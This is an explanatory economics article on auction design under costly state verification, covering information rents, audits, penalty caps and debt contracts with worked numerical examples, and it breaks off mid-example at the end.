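# Optimal auctions with costly state verification

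## Why bidders keep part of the gain in a cash auction

An auction is a set of rules that uses bids to choose a winner and set payments. It is optimal when no other rules would earn the seller more on average, given what the seller knows about the bidders. In costly state verification, one party sees a fact, such as how much a business earned last year, and another party can learn it only by paying for an audit. Both ideas apply when someone auctions an asset whose later income the seller won't see, such as a patent licence or the right to run a casino. The seller can take cash on the day of the sale, and can also ask for a share of the later income and pay auditors to check that income.

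Whether audits are worth their cost depends on how much money the seller would leave with the bidders if she could not audit. The theory of cash auctions, in which payments depend only on the bids, gives that amount.

### One licence and one buyer

Suppose a seller owns a licence she has no use for, and only one firm might buy it. Based on what it knows about its customers and costs, the firm expects to earn θ from the licence. This expectation is the firm's *type*. The seller knows only that θ is equally likely to be any value between $0.2 million and $1.2 million. (All amounts from here on are in millions of dollars.) The average type is 0.70, so if the firm always got the licence, the two sides would have an average gain of 0.70 to divide.

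If the seller could see θ, she would set a price just below it and keep nearly all of the gain. She can't, and asking the firm doesn't help, because a firm that expects to earn 1.0 and knows it must pay whatever it reports will report a lower value, such as 0.2. The firm's knowledge of θ is its private information, and the expected gain it keeps because of this knowledge is its *information rent*.

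The seller's obvious option is to set a fixed price. At a price of 0.2 every type buys, and the seller collects 0.2 while the firm keeps 0.5 on average. At a higher price p the firm buys only if θ is at least p, which happens with probability 1.2 − p, so the seller expects p × (1.2 − p). This is largest at p = 0.6, where the firm buys six times in ten and expected revenue is 0.36. Firms that buy expect to earn 0.9 on average and pay 0.6, so the rent, averaged over all types, is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The remaining 0.16 of the licence's average value of 0.7 is lost because θ is below 0.6 in four cases out of ten, and the firm then doesn't buy a licence that would have earned 0.4 on average.

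Someone with no use for a licence would turn down 0.5 for it for the same reason that a piano's owner asks for more than the piano is worth to her. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) uses the piano example to explain this motive. If the owner asks exactly what the piano is worth to her, she gains nothing from selling it, so she loses nothing by asking slightly more, and she gains if the buyer accepts. She therefore always asks for more than her own valuation, and some sales fall through even though the buyer values the piano more than she does.

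In the piano story, neither side knows the other's valuation, and the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary scheme can bring about every worthwhile trade in this situation. The licence seller's position is different because everyone knows the licence is worth nothing to her. She could guarantee a sale by asking 0.2, but she gives up the 0.16 on purpose because getting it would cost her more than that in rent.

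### Why no cleverer scheme beats the price

Instead of posting a price, the seller could haggle over several rounds, or offer the firm a fifty per cent chance of the licence for a smaller sum. There are infinitely many such schemes, so they can't all be checked one at a time.

The *revelation principle* lets the seller limit her search for the best scheme to questionnaires in which no firm gains by misstating its type. A questionnaire of this kind can replace any scheme, however elaborate. The firm states its type, and the seller carries out whatever would have happened if a firm of that type had played the original scheme in its own interest. A firm of type 1.0 gains nothing by stating 0.7, because it would get the result of playing the original scheme as a 0.7 firm does, an option it already had and didn't choose. The questionnaire therefore leads to the same sales and payments as the original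 scheme. The seller need not actually run a questionnaire. Once she has found the best one, she can look for an ordinary auction or price that produces the same result.

*Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the revelation principle, in 1973, and several economists with independently extending it a few years later. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) then used the principle to find the auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue.

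For a single buyer, the questionnaire consists of two functions: q(θ), the probability that a firm stating θ gets the licence, and t(θ), the firm's expected payment. An honest firm's rent is U(θ) = θq(θ) − t(θ). Two conditions limit the seller's choice. *Incentive compatibility* requires that no type do better by stating another type. The *participation constraint* requires that U(θ) be at least zero for every type, since the firm can decline to take part.

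Now let a firm of type θ pretend to be a lower type s. It gets the licence with probability q(s) and pays t(s), which leaves it with θq(s) − t(s). That is what an honest s would get, plus the extra value θ − s whenever the licence comes its way. Honesty therefore pays only if

U(θ) ≥ U(s) + (θ − s) q(s).

All of the rent comes from this inequality. If the seller sells to type 0.6 for certain, type 1.0 must get a rent of at least 0.4, whatever else the seller does.

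The low type must not want to pretend to be the high one either, and the same reasoning run the other way gives U(θ) − U(s) ≤ (θ − s) q(θ). Put the two inequalities together and two things follow. The probability q can never fall as the type rises. And as s moves up towards θ, the inequalities squeeze the rate at which the rent grows until it equals q(θ) itself. Adding up that growth from the bottom of the range gives

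U(θ) = U(0.2) + ∫ q(s) ds, with s running from 0.2 to θ.

Apart from the constant U(0.2), the rent depends only on which types get the licence, not on the payments. The seller wants that constant to be as small as possible, and the participation constraint requires it to be at least zero, so she sets it to zero.

What remains is to average over types. Let F(s) be the probability that the type is s or lower, and f(s) the density, which measures how thickly types cluster around s. Selling to type s with probability q(s) raises the rent of every type above s, and those types make up a share 1 − F(s) of the population. So the expected rent is the integral of (1 − F(s)) q(s). The expected gain from trade is the integral of s q(s) f(s). The seller keeps the difference:

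expected revenue = ∫ q(θ) [θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] f(θ) dθ.

The term in square brackets is the *virtual value* of type θ. It equals what type θ expects to earn, minus the rent that allocating to type θ creates for all higher types.

In the licence example, f = 1 and 1 − F(θ) = 1.2 − θ, so the virtual value is 2θ − 1.2. The top type, 1.2, has a virtual value of 1.2 because there are no higher types to collect extra rent. Type 0.9 has a virtual value of 0.6, and type 0.5 has a virtual value of −0.2, even though it places a positive value on the licence.

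A small price cut shows why a virtual value can be negative. Suppose the seller lowers her price from 0.51 to 0.50. With probability 0.01 she gains a buyer who pays 0.50, which adds 0.005 to her expected revenue. With probability 0.69 the buyer would have bought anyway and now pays 0.01 less, which subtracts 0.0069. The net change is −0.0019. Dividing by the 0.01 probability of a new buyer gives −0.19, the virtual value at the midpoint of the two prices.

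Revenue is a weighted sum of virtual values, so the seller maximizes it by setting q = 1 wherever the virtual value is positive and q = 0 wherever it is negative. The virtual value, 2θ − 1.2, is zero at θ = 0.6. A posted price of 0.6 implements this rule, so neither haggling nor selling lotteries can earn more than 0.36.

Bulow and Roberts (1989) pointed out in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* that the virtual value is a monopolist's marginal revenue, a concept taught in introductory economics. If the probability of a sale is treated as a quantity, the line linking price to that probability is a demand curve, and the virtual value is the marginal revenue derived from it. The monopolist holds back output for the same reason that the licence seller refuses to sell for less than 0.6.

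### Several bidders

When several firms compete, each firm's chance of winning also depends on what the others state. Myerson's argument still holds if q(θ) is the firm's chance of winning averaged over its rivals' possible types. He assumes that types are statistically independent and that everyone is risk neutral, caring only about average gains. Expected revenue is then the expected virtual value of whichever firm wins, counting zero when nobody does. So the seller should compute each firm's virtual value from its statement, give the licence to the firm with the highest value if that value is not negative, and otherwise keep the licence.

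The winner pays the lowest type it could have stated and still won, so its statement affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. As Bulow and Roberts explain, this means a firm does best by stating its true type, whatever its rivals do. Overstating can only add wins at prices above what the licence is worth to the firm, and understating can only make it miss a purchase it would have wanted.

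When the bidders all look alike to the seller, ranking them by virtual value is the same as ranking them by type. In the optimal auction, the highest bidder then wins and pays the second-highest bid or a *reserve price*, whichever is larger. The reserve is the type at which the virtual value reaches zero, so in the licence example it stays at 0.6 for any number of bidders.

Two such firms bid for the licence. With probability 0.36 both types are above 0.6, and the winner pays the lower of the two, which averages 0.8. With probability 0.48 only one firm's type is above 0.6, and that firm pays the reserve of 0.6. With probability 0.16 neither type is above 0.6, and the seller keeps the licence. Expected revenue is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.576.

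| Cash sale of the licence ($ millions) | Revenue | Bidders' rent | Lost through no sale | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, price 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.700 |
| One buyer, price 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Two bidders, no reserve | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.867 |
| Two bidders, reserve 0.6 | 0.576 | 0.216 | 0.075 | 0.867 |

Adding a second bidder raises the seller's revenue from 0.200 to 0.533 without a reserve price, and setting a reserve then adds only 0.043. The two firms together still keep 0.216, about a quarter of the total possible gain.

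Reserve prices can matter much more in practice. In the field experiment in *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reserve prices raised a major publisher's revenue by 35% over a reserve of zero. But the advertisers in that market seemed to need a minimum number of advertisements to reach enough people. Myerson's model does not include this need, so the 35% is not a clean test of his formula.

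The seller cannot capture the 0.216 by changing the auction format. Since payments dropped out of the rent formula, any two auctions that pick the same winner in every case and leave the lowest type with nothing earn the same on average, a result called revenue equivalence. In the licence example, a sealed-bid auction with a minimum bid of 0.6, in which the winner pays its own bid, also brings in 0.576. The firms bid below their values by just enough that average revenue is unchanged.

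When the bidders differ in ways the seller can see, the bidder with the highest value may lose. Bulow and Roberts give a case in which bidder A's value lies anywhere from 0 to 10 and bidder B's anywhere from 10 to 30, all values equally likely. In an open ascending auction, B always wins and pays A's value, which averages 5. A minimum bid of 15 raises expected revenue to 11.25, and Myerson's rule raises it further, to about 12.08. The virtual values are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B, so if A's value is 8 and B's is 17, A has the higher virtual value, 6 to 4, and gets the item for 7. The threat of losing to A, even when A values the item less, keeps B from posing as a bidder with a value barely above 10.

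### What the result takes for granted

The method works only if virtual values rise with type, as they do in the licence example. If they fall over some range, the method would favour a lower type over a higher one, and some bidders would gain by misreporting their types. Myerson solves this by flattening the virtual values over an interval that includes the fall and treating all types in that interval alike.

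Independence matters far more, as an example from Myerson shows. Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100, and each thinks the other is twice as likely as not to have the same value as his own. Any bidder who claims a low value must also accept a side bet, in which he pays the seller 30 if the other bidder turns out to be high and receives 15 if the other is low. An honest low bidder breaks even on the bet on average. A high bidder posing as low expects to lose 15 on it, which exactly cancels his expected gain from getting the object cheaply. The seller can therefore charge high bidders the full 100 and collect 70 on average, which is the object's entire expected value, so the bidders keep no rent.

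Few people would expect to see such an auction in practice, since the seller sometimes pays the bidders and a low bidder can owe 30 without winning the asset. Ball and Pekkarinen (2026), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, call schemes of this kind unrealistic and, like most of the literature, assume independent types. They interpret the assumption as applying to whatever remains private after accounting for public information about the asset. The rents in the table above exist because, under this assumption, the seller cannot learn anything about one firm's type from another's.

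The seller must also have the right probabilities for the bidders' types, though mistakes here do less damage. Myerson notes that his payment rule keeps bidders willing to take part and honest even when she misjudges these probabilities. She sets the wrong reserve and earns less than she could have. She must also be able to bind herself to the rules in advance, which economists call *commitment*. A firm that turns down 0.6 reveals that its type is lower, and the seller would then like to try again at 0.3. A firm that expects this has a reason to refuse 0.6 even when it would otherwise have paid.

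### Income that only the winner sees

After the sale, the licence earns its owner the *realised income* π, which may differ from the expected income θ. A firm of type 0.9 might earn 0.7 in a bad year and 1.1 in a good one. In a cash auction this difference doesn't affect the seller, because the payments are already fixed and a risk-neutral firm bids according to its expected income.

Ball and Pekkarinen explain that the seller gains nothing by asking the winner afterwards how much it earned, and charging accordingly, if nobody can check the answer. Only the winner sees π, so it will report whichever figure leads to the smallest bill. The payment after the sale then can't vary with income, and the seller can do no better than Myerson's auction.

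Audits can reduce the rent the seller has to leave to bidders. Suppose she can pay an amount c, the *audit cost*, to learn π, and can make the winner's final payment depend on what she finds. Without audits, type 1.0 earns its rent because it can pass for type 0.6 and pay the same price. It can still tell that lie when audits are possible, but its income will be 0.4 higher on average than that of a true 0.6, and a payment that rises with audited income takes back part of the difference. This makes lying less attractive, so the seller can prevent it with less rent. She must weigh this saving against the cost of the audits.

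The idea of paying for verification goes back to Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In the basic model, one of two parties has a random income that the other can observe only if someone pays for an audit. The two agree in advance when to verify and how much money will change hands. Townsend wanted to explain why so many real contracts, including ordinary debt, do not depend on most of what happens after they are signed. Neither party in the model starts with private information about the future income, whereas a bidder for a licence does, so the auction has to account for that information as well as for the income that only the winner sees later.

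## Deciding how harsh penalties may be

An audit changes what a bidder reports only if he pays more when it exposes a lie. So the seller must determine how much more she may charge before she decides whom to audit. If there is no limit, the design problem is trivial because she can audit almost nobody, threaten an enormous fine, and keep nearly the whole gain from trade.

### A buyer with two possible values

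Suppose a buyer values a good at either $100 or $60, with equal chance, and only he knows which. Without audits, the seller's best price is $60. Both types buy, and the high type keeps a rent of $40. A price of $100 would sell only half the time and bring in $50 on average.

The seller can now learn the buyer's value by paying an audit cost k. A buyer who claims the low value pays 60, and she audits him with probability a. If she catches him lying, he pays a further f. A high-value buyer who lies gets a good worth 100 for 60 and expects to pay af in fines, so the lie is worth 40 − af to him. She must leave him at least that much if he tells the truth, so she can charge a buyer who reports the high value up to 60 + af. She has no reason to audit that buyer, since nobody gains by overstating his value.

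Half the time she collects 60 + af, and half the time she collects 60 and spends ak on audits:

profit = ½(60 + af) + ½(60 − ak) = 60 + a(f − k)/2.

The formula holds while af is at most 40, because beyond that point the honest high type would pay more than 100. Auditing is worthwhile whenever the fine is larger than the audit cost. The seller never collects a fine, but the threat of one lets her charge a higher price.

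Let k = 10. With a fine of 40, she must audit every low claim to remove the rent, and she earns 75. With a fine of 80, she needs to audit only half of them and earns 77.5. With a fine of 400, she audits one in ten and earns 79.5. The good is worth 80 on average, so she then falls short by only 0.5, all of it spent on audits. In general, the smallest audit probability that removes the rent is 40/f, which makes her profit 80 − 20k/f. She always earns more with a larger fine, so there is no best one.

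The argument is well known in the economics of crime and goes back to Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. If offenders care only about the average punishment, a government can save on police and courts by catching very few people and fining them heavily. Risk aversion alone doesn't invalidate the argument for buyers, because an honest buyer never pays the fine as long as audits are always accurate, and a liar who dislikes risk is easier to deter.

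*Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) has a version of the condition that fits many kinds of lie. Let H be a bidder's payoff from honesty, L his payoff from a lie that goes undetected, and P his payoff under the harshest punishment the rules allow. Honesty is his best choice if

H ≥ (1 − a)L + aP, or equivalently a ≥ (L − H)/(L − P).

To deter lying, the seller must audit with a probability at least equal to a bidder's gain from an undetected lie divided by the bidder's loss from getting caught. If there is no limit on how harsh the penalty can be, this minimum probability can be made as close to zero as the seller likes.

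### When everyone can see the income

Auditing the buyer revealed his value directly, but auditing a licence holder reveals only its realised income, and a low income doesn't prove that the firm lied about its type. The seller can still take the whole gain if nothing limits the payments. The reason is easiest to see when income is public and costs nothing to check.

Hansen (1985), in *Auctions with contingent payments*, first showed that a seller can earn more by taking bids in shares of income than in cash. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Bidding with Securities*, explain his result with two bidders, Alice and Bob. The project needs an investment of $1 million, and Alice expects it to bring in $4 million while Bob expects $3 million. In a second-price cash auction, Alice bids $3 million, Bob bids $2 million, and Alice wins and pays $2 million. If they bid shares of the income instead,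 Alice bids three quarters and Bob bids two thirds. Alice wins and gives up two thirds of her income, which is $2.67 million. Her rent falls from $1 million to $0.33 million because Bob's bid now sets a price that rises with her income.

In *Ex Post Information in Auctions*, Riley (1988) found that royalties also raise revenue in sealed-bid auctions when the bidders' private information is correlated. DeMarzo and colleagues note that his result holds only if bidders with higher types bid more in equilibrium.

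An auction with share bids can also pick the wrong winner. Che and Kim, in a 2009 comment on *Bidding with Securities*, assumed that projects with higher returns cost more to carry out, and showed that share bids may then bring in less than cash bids. Suppose Alice has to invest 2 million to earn 4 million, while Bob has to invest 1.2 million to earn 3 million. Alice's project is still better, with a net gain of 2 million against Bob's 1.8 million. But she can offer at most half of her income, while Bob can offer 60 per cent of his. Bob wins and pays the share Alice bid, half of his 3 million, or 1.5 million. A cash auction would have sold to Alice for 1.8 million.

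When everyone needs the same investment, the seller can take nearly all of Alice's remaining 0.33 million by paying part of the winner's investment, as Crémer (1987) pointed out in a comment also called *Auctions with Contingent Payments*. If the seller covers 0.9 million in the earlier case where both bidders need 1 million, Alice has only 0.1 million at stake and can offer 97.5 per cent of her income, while Bob can offer 96.7 per cent. Alice pays 3.87 million, and the seller keeps 2.97 million of a possible 3 million after the subsidy. As the subsidy approaches the full 1 million, Alice's rent approaches zero.

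For the licence, which needs no investment, Ball and Pekkarinen give a scheme that achieves full extraction exactly. The seller runs a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. Once the winner's income is known, the winner pays the seller the difference if its income is above its bid, and the seller refunds the difference if it is below. A firm that bids 0.9 million pays another 0.2 million if it earns 1.1 million and gets 0.2 million back if it earns 0.7 million, so its total payment equals its income. With the two bidders of the earlier licence example, the seller would collect the whole possible gain of 0.867 million, compared with 0.576 million in the best cash auction.

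Every firm's payoff is zero whatever the bids, so no firm gains or loses by bidding falsely. Honest bidding is therefore one equilibrium, but so is any other pattern of bids, including those in which the weaker firm wins.

If income is private and audits are costly, the seller can combine this scheme with the huge fine. Ball and Pekkarinen let her audit the winner with a small probability ε and multiply the payment due after the audit by 1/ε. Average payments stay the same, and the average cost of auditing approaches zero as ε does. If ε is 1/100, the firm that bid 0.9 million and earned 1.1 million would owe 20 million after an audit. If it had earned 0.7 million, the seller would owe it 20 million. Nobody writes licences like this, so a useful theory has to include whatever prevents them.

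### What stops the fine from growing

One limit on penalties is the bidder's ability to pay. Under *limited liability*, the seller can take only what the asset earns, or that plus the bidder's other wealth. A buyer who has paid 60 for a good worth 100 to him can lose at most another 40 if he has nothing else. He can pay a fine of 400 only if he has another 360. DeMarzo and colleagues apply the limit in both directions, so the payment to the seller must lie between zero and the project's income. This rules out Crémer's subsidy, because a seller with no cash can't pay the winner's costs. Border and Sobel's 1987 paper on tax audits, a single-party problem, also studied a rule against net payments to the taxpayer.

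In other settings, the worst the seller can do is withhold the good. Ball and Pekkarinen mention models in which she checks a bidder before the sale and, if she finds that he lied, can only exclude him. A buyer who is caught gets nothing and pays nothing, so he loses only the 40 that the lie would have gained him. A liar therefore still gains on average if the audit probability is below one.

A right to walk away after an inspection has much the same effect. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, study a government buyer that can inspect a contractor's costs before production starts, as the US Defense Contract Audit Agency generally does before a contract is awarded. In their model, the contractor may refuse the deal after learning the inspection result and the terms, so a detected lie can never leave it with a loss. They point out that a cap on fines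 would not provide this protection, because the government could keep the payment within bounds but demand an enormous quantity in return, which would also ruin the contractor.

The remaining limit is on how fast payments rise with income, not how large they get. Ball and Pekkarinen cap this rate at ϕ, the *penalty sensitivity*, a number between 0 and 1. So in the two-type example, an audit that finds a value of 100 instead of 60 can raise the payment by at most 40ϕ.

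| Limit on what a detected lie can cost | Largest fine f | Share of low claims audited | Profit (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | unbounded | close to 0 | close to 80 |
| The good's value plus 40 of other wealth | 80 | 1/2 | 77.5 |
| The good's value only | 40 | 1 | 75 |
| Loss of the good, or a right to walk away | 40 | 1 | 75 |
| Cap with ϕ = 1 | 40 | 1 | 75 |
| Cap with ϕ = 1/2 | 20 | 1 | 65 |
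| Cap with ϕ = 1/4 | 10 | any | 60 |

With ϕ at one half, the high type keeps a rent of 20 even though the seller audits every low claim. With ϕ at one quarter, the fine only matches the audit cost, so the seller does no better by auditing than by posting a price of 60. Several of the limits on penalties give the same profit here because only one lie is worth telling, and it gains the buyer 40. The limits differ when income is uncertain. A firm whose licence earns 0.7 million in a bad year can end up paying more than that under the cap, for example if it paid 0.8 million upfront, but not under limited liability.

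### A cap on how steeply payments rise

Write p(π) for the penalty a winner pays when an audit finds that the asset earned π, with everything he reported earlier held fixed. Ball and Pekkarinen require that for any two incomes π and π̂, with π̂ the larger,

0 ≤ p(π̂) − p(π) ≤ ϕ(π̂ − π).

"Optimal auctions with costly state verification" calls this condition *generalized double monotonicity*. If ϕ is 0.4, an audit that finds 1.1 million instead of 0.7 million can raise the penalty by at most 0.16 million. The winner keeps at least 1 − ϕ of each extra dollar of audited income, and at most the whole dollar. When ϕ equals 1, the condition becomes ordinary double monotonicity, a standard assumption in research on how firms design securities.

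The usual defence of the condition is that the winner can tamper with the income. If the penalty fell as income rose, he could put some of his own cash into the business, show a higher income and pay less. If the penalty rose by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of income, he would be better off destroying that dollar. The upper bound keeps the seller from taking everything. The lower bound of zero matters little, since Ball and Pekkarinen's optimal auction stays optimal even if penalties may fall with income at up to some fixed rate.

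Instead of burning money, a winner can usually divert it and enjoy part of it, for example by paying a relative for unneeded work. Suppose each diverted dollar is worth 60 cents to him. If the penalty takes 50 cents of each recorded dollar, he keeps 50 cents by recording the dollar and gets 60 by diverting it, so he diverts it. The seller can take at most 40 cents without making diversion more attractive, so ϕ is 0.4. Ball and Pekkarinen also interpret ϕ as the probability that an audit uncovers the income rather than finding nothing. If the penalty after a successful audit can rise by up to a dollar for each extra dollar of income, the average penalty rises by at most ϕ dollars.

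The cap prevents the seller from making up for rare audits with harsher penalties, because it limits the penalty after each audit rather than the average penalty over all winners. If she audits one winner in a hundred, she can recover at most ϕ cents, on average, from each extra dollar, so she has to audit more often to recover more.

The tampering argument doesn't fully justify this cap. A risk-neutral winner who must decide whether to divert money before he knows if an audit is coming cares only about the average penalty. For him, a 1-in-100 chance of an audit that takes $40 for each extra dollar is no worse than a certain audit that takes 40 cents. The cap follows from tampering only if he can still hide or destroy income after he learns of the audit. If he can't, the case against rare audits with harsh penalties rests on limited liability, since few firms could pay $40 for every dollar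 an auditor finds.

### What the cap leaves out

Ball and Pekkarinen acknowledge that their model treats moral hazard, the risk that the winner behaves differently because of the contract, only in reduced form, through the cap. Below the cap, the asset earns the same whether the winner keeps all of each extra dollar or almost none of it. Raising ϕ therefore never hurts the seller in the model, and with free audits and ϕ equal to 1, she takes the entire gain, even though the winner then has no reason to run the business well.

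Jun and Wolfstetter (2012), in *Security bid auctions for agency contracts*, show how much this can matter. In their model, the winner's output is his ability plus his effort, and the seller can observe the output but not the effort. In one example, low effort adds 2 to output and costs the winner 1, while high effort adds 3.3 and costs 1.5. High effort is worthwhile because it adds 1.3 more to output and costs only 0.5 more. But if the seller takes a share s of the output, the winner gains only (1 − s) × 1.3 from working harder, which covers the extra cost only if s is below about 0.62.

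Crémer's scheme pushes that share towards 1, so the winner chooses low effort. With two bidders whose abilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Jun and Wolfstetter's formulas give the seller about 1.67 under full extraction and 2.13 in a plain cash auction. Under full extraction she takes the whole gain, but the winner's low effort makes it much smaller. Jun and Wolfstetter find that a share auction with a cash payment to or from the winner tends to do best, because the seller can adjust the payment until the share is low enough to keep the winner working.

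The winner may also fail to invest. DeMarzo and colleagues show that if the seller can't verify the investment and every permitted bid includes a subsidy for it, all bidders make the highest bid allowed, the winner keeps the subsidy without investing, and the seller loses money. This can happen without subsidies too. In several oil lease auctions run by the US Department of the Interior, companies won by bidding high royalty rates, but their share of the revenue would then have been too small to justify drilling, so they left the fields undeveloped and the government received almost nothing.

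A seller who wants to use the cap must therefore consider both effort and tampering when choosing ϕ. If the winner could enjoy only 10 cents of each diverted dollar, the diversion argument would allow a ϕ of 0.9, but in Jun and Wolfstetter's illustration any share above 0.62 makes the winner stop working hard. The choice also sets the royalty rate, because in Ball and Pekkarinen's optimal auction the winner pays royalties at the rate ϕ until he reaches his royalty cap.

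## Setting repayments and audits for a single party

Payments and audits are easiest to work out when there is no competition. One party, the *agent*, knows its own income or wealth, and a principal such as a lender, an insurer or a tax authority decides what to charge and when to audit. The only limit on penalties in the models below is the agent's ability to pay.

### A loan repaid from income that only the firm sees

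Suppose a firm needs to borrow 0.3 (amounts are again in millions of dollars) for a project. The project's income π will be between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and neither side knows it in advance. Afterwards only the firm sees π, but the lender can learn it by paying an audit cost c of 0.1. Competing lenders need only break even, so the firm can get the loan on any terms that bring the lender 0.3 on average after audit costs. For each income the firm might report, the lender must either audit for certain or not audit at all.

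Townsend proved that all reports the lender doesn't audit must lead to the same payment. If one such report led to a payment of 0.5 and another to a payment of 0.4, a firm that could pay 0.5 would always make the second report. For a loan, the single payment is the face value D. An audited firm can't owe more than D, or it would pay D and avoid the audit.

Given these two facts, the lender audits a firm if and only if it earned less than D. A firm that earned less than D can't pay D, so it has to report a low income and accept an audit. Auditing a firm that earned more than D would cost 0.1 and bring in at most D, which the firm would have paid anyway. The royalty cap in Ball and Pekkarinen's auction similarly limits audits, since a winner who reports owing the full cap isn't audited.

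When the firm is risk-neutral, the optimal contract lets the lender take all of a defaulting firm's income after an audit. If the firm kept a quarter of its income, the lender would have to raise the face value D to 0.524 in this example to make up the loss, which would lead to more defaults and more audits. If the firm kept half, the lender could collect at most 0.27 on average after audit costs, so the firm would get no loan.

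The result is an ordinary debt contract, in which the firm pays D if it can, and otherwise the lender audits and takes what there is. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, proved that this contract is optimal for a risk-neutral borrower and lender. For the loan of 0.3, the lender collects D with probability 1 − D. With probability D the firm defaults, and the lender then collects D/2 on average and spends 0.1. The face value must satisfy

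D(1 − D) + D²/2 − 0.1D = 0.3,

which gives D ≈ 0.442. Because income is uniform between 0 and 1, 0.442 is also the probability of an audit. The project earns 0.5 on average, of which the lender keeps 0.3, audits use up 0.044 and the firm keeps 0.156. If audits were free, D would be 0.368.

The lender could ask for a share of the income instead. It would then have to audit every time, because an unaudited firm would report no income. To have 0.3 left after spending 0.1 on the audit, the lender would need 80 per cent of the income, and the firm would keep only 0.1. Townsend offered this as a simple explanation of why firms owned by a few insiders borrow with bonds that promise a fixed sum. Outside shareholders would have to verify the profits every year, while bondholders need to verify them only when the firm fails to pay.

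Audit costs also limit how much the firm can borrow. A higher face value brings in more from firms that can pay, but it causes more defaults. Above D = 0.9, the extra audits cost more than the higher face value brings in. At D = 0.9 the lender collects 0.405 on average after audit costs, so a project that needs 0.45 gets no loan even though it would earn 0.5 on average. Gale and Hellwig find that when project size can vary, the firm never invests more than it would if everyone could see its income, and invests strictly less whenever costly bankruptcy is possible.

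The firm can make an audit less likely by investing its own money. If it puts in 0.1 and borrows 0.2, the face value and the probability of an audit both fall to 0.260. Attar and Campioni, in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, explain that the firm may as well put all its wealth into the project, since keeping some of it outside and pledging it to the lender gives the same result. However, Gale and Hellwig give conditions under which a richer borrower invests less in total.

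Townsend applied the same reasoning to insurance. A household always pays a premium and files a claim only if its loss exceeds a deductible. The insurer checks the claims. Small losses go uninsured because verifying them would cost more than the protection is worth to the household. Here the agent buys the contract because it dislikes risk, and this changes what happens after an audit. When the audit cost is fixed and the principal is risk neutral, the audited agent is left with the same positive amount however low its income was, provided the principal can afford this. A risk-averse borrower in default would likewise be left with a positive amount.

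### When the principal can audit at random

Debt is optimal here only because the lender must audit each report either always or never. Townsend showed that a random audit can do better, and he regarded this as a major criticism of his own result.

His argument uses two possible incomes, say 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the debt contract has a face value of 0.4. If the lender audits every low report, a firm that earned 0.8 and reports 0.2 loses the whole 0.8, although honesty would have cost it only 0.4. This penalty is much larger than it needs to be to deter the lie. If the lender instead audits low reports with probability a, lying costs the firm 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) on average, which is at least 0.4 when a is at least one third. The lender can therefore skip two audits in three without giving up any repayment. Townsend added that if an agent is so risk averse that being left with nothing is infinitely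 bad, the audits can be as rare as the principal likes, much as with Becker's huge fines.

With many possible incomes, a lender that audits less often must also change the repayments. Under the debt contract, a firm that earned exactly 0.442 hands over all of it, so it has nothing to lose from a false report and will lie if there is any chance of avoiding an audit. To make random audits work, the lender has to leave such firms some income and collect more from firms that earned more.

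Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, assume that both sides are risk neutral and that the principal may never make a net payment to the agent. They find that in an efficient scheme, the payment demanded before an audit rises with the agent's wealth, and the probability of an audit falls. Audits are generally random, and an agent whose audited report proves true gets a rebate. In an earlier version, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (Border and Sobel, 1985), the principal is the US tax authority and the rebates go to truthful taxpayers. Unlike a borrower or a bidder, a taxpayer can't decline to take part, so there is no participation constraint.

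The principal pays the rebate only after an audit confirms the agent's report, because this leaves honest agents some of their wealth without making it more attractive to imitate them. A lower payment for everyone who reports a wealth of 50 would also benefit a richer agent who falsely reports 50. The richer agent never receives the rebate, because the audit would expose the lie.

### How little auditing is enough

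Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, turn this reasoning into formulas for the smallest audit probabilities that work. In their version, the agent hands over an amount y and declares that this is all it has. The principal then audits with probability a(y). If an audit finds more than y, the principal can seize everything. Otherwise the principal keeps y and pays a refund, which may depend on whether it audited. The agent cannot overstate its wealth, because it cannot hand over money it doesn't have.

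Let λ(x) be the average payment the principal wants from an honest agent with wealth x. An agent with wealth x who hands over only y loses x if the principal audits, and y minus any refund if it doesn't. Suppose first that agents receive refunds only after an audit. The lie then costs ax + (1 − a)y on average, and it must cost at least λ(x). This requires an audit probability of at least (λ(x) − y)/(x − y). The principal has to deter every richer agent, so it needs the largest of these values:

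α(y) = max over x > y of (λ(x) − y)/(x − y).

Sometimes the refund after an audit can't be large enough. The principal can return at most the y it received plus its own funds, τ. Once it has reached this maximum, it can lower the honest agent's average payment further only by also paying a refund without an audit, and a liar can collect that one. The minimum audit probability is then

β(y) = max over x ≥ y of (λ(x) − λ(y))/(x + τ).

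In both formulas, the principal doesn't audit if the result is zero or negative. The required audit probability is the larger of α(y) and β(y). Kattwinkel and Preusser show that α is larger at low wealth and β at high wealth, with at most one switch between them. So the principal first pays refunds only after audits, and starts paying them without an audit only where the refund after an audit has reached its maximum.

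These probabilities are efficient in Border and Sobel's sense: the principal can't collect more from any type of agent, or audit any type less, without collecting less from some type or auditing some type more. Kattwinkel and Preusser add a stricter test, called *tightness*. A scheme is tight if the principal can't earn more from any type, or make any type's best lie more costly, without earning less from some type or making some type's best lie less costly. A principal that wants to maximize profit need only consider tight schemes. In every tight scheme, the average payment rises with wealth at a rate that never increases, and the poorest type pays everything it has.

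The formulas can be applied to a simple tax. The numbers that follow are a calculation from the formulas, not an example in the paper. Wealth is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100, in thousands of dollars, and the principal has no funds of its own, so τ = 0. It wants to collect the 40 that everyone has and half of anything above that, or

λ(x) = 40 + 0.5(x − 40).

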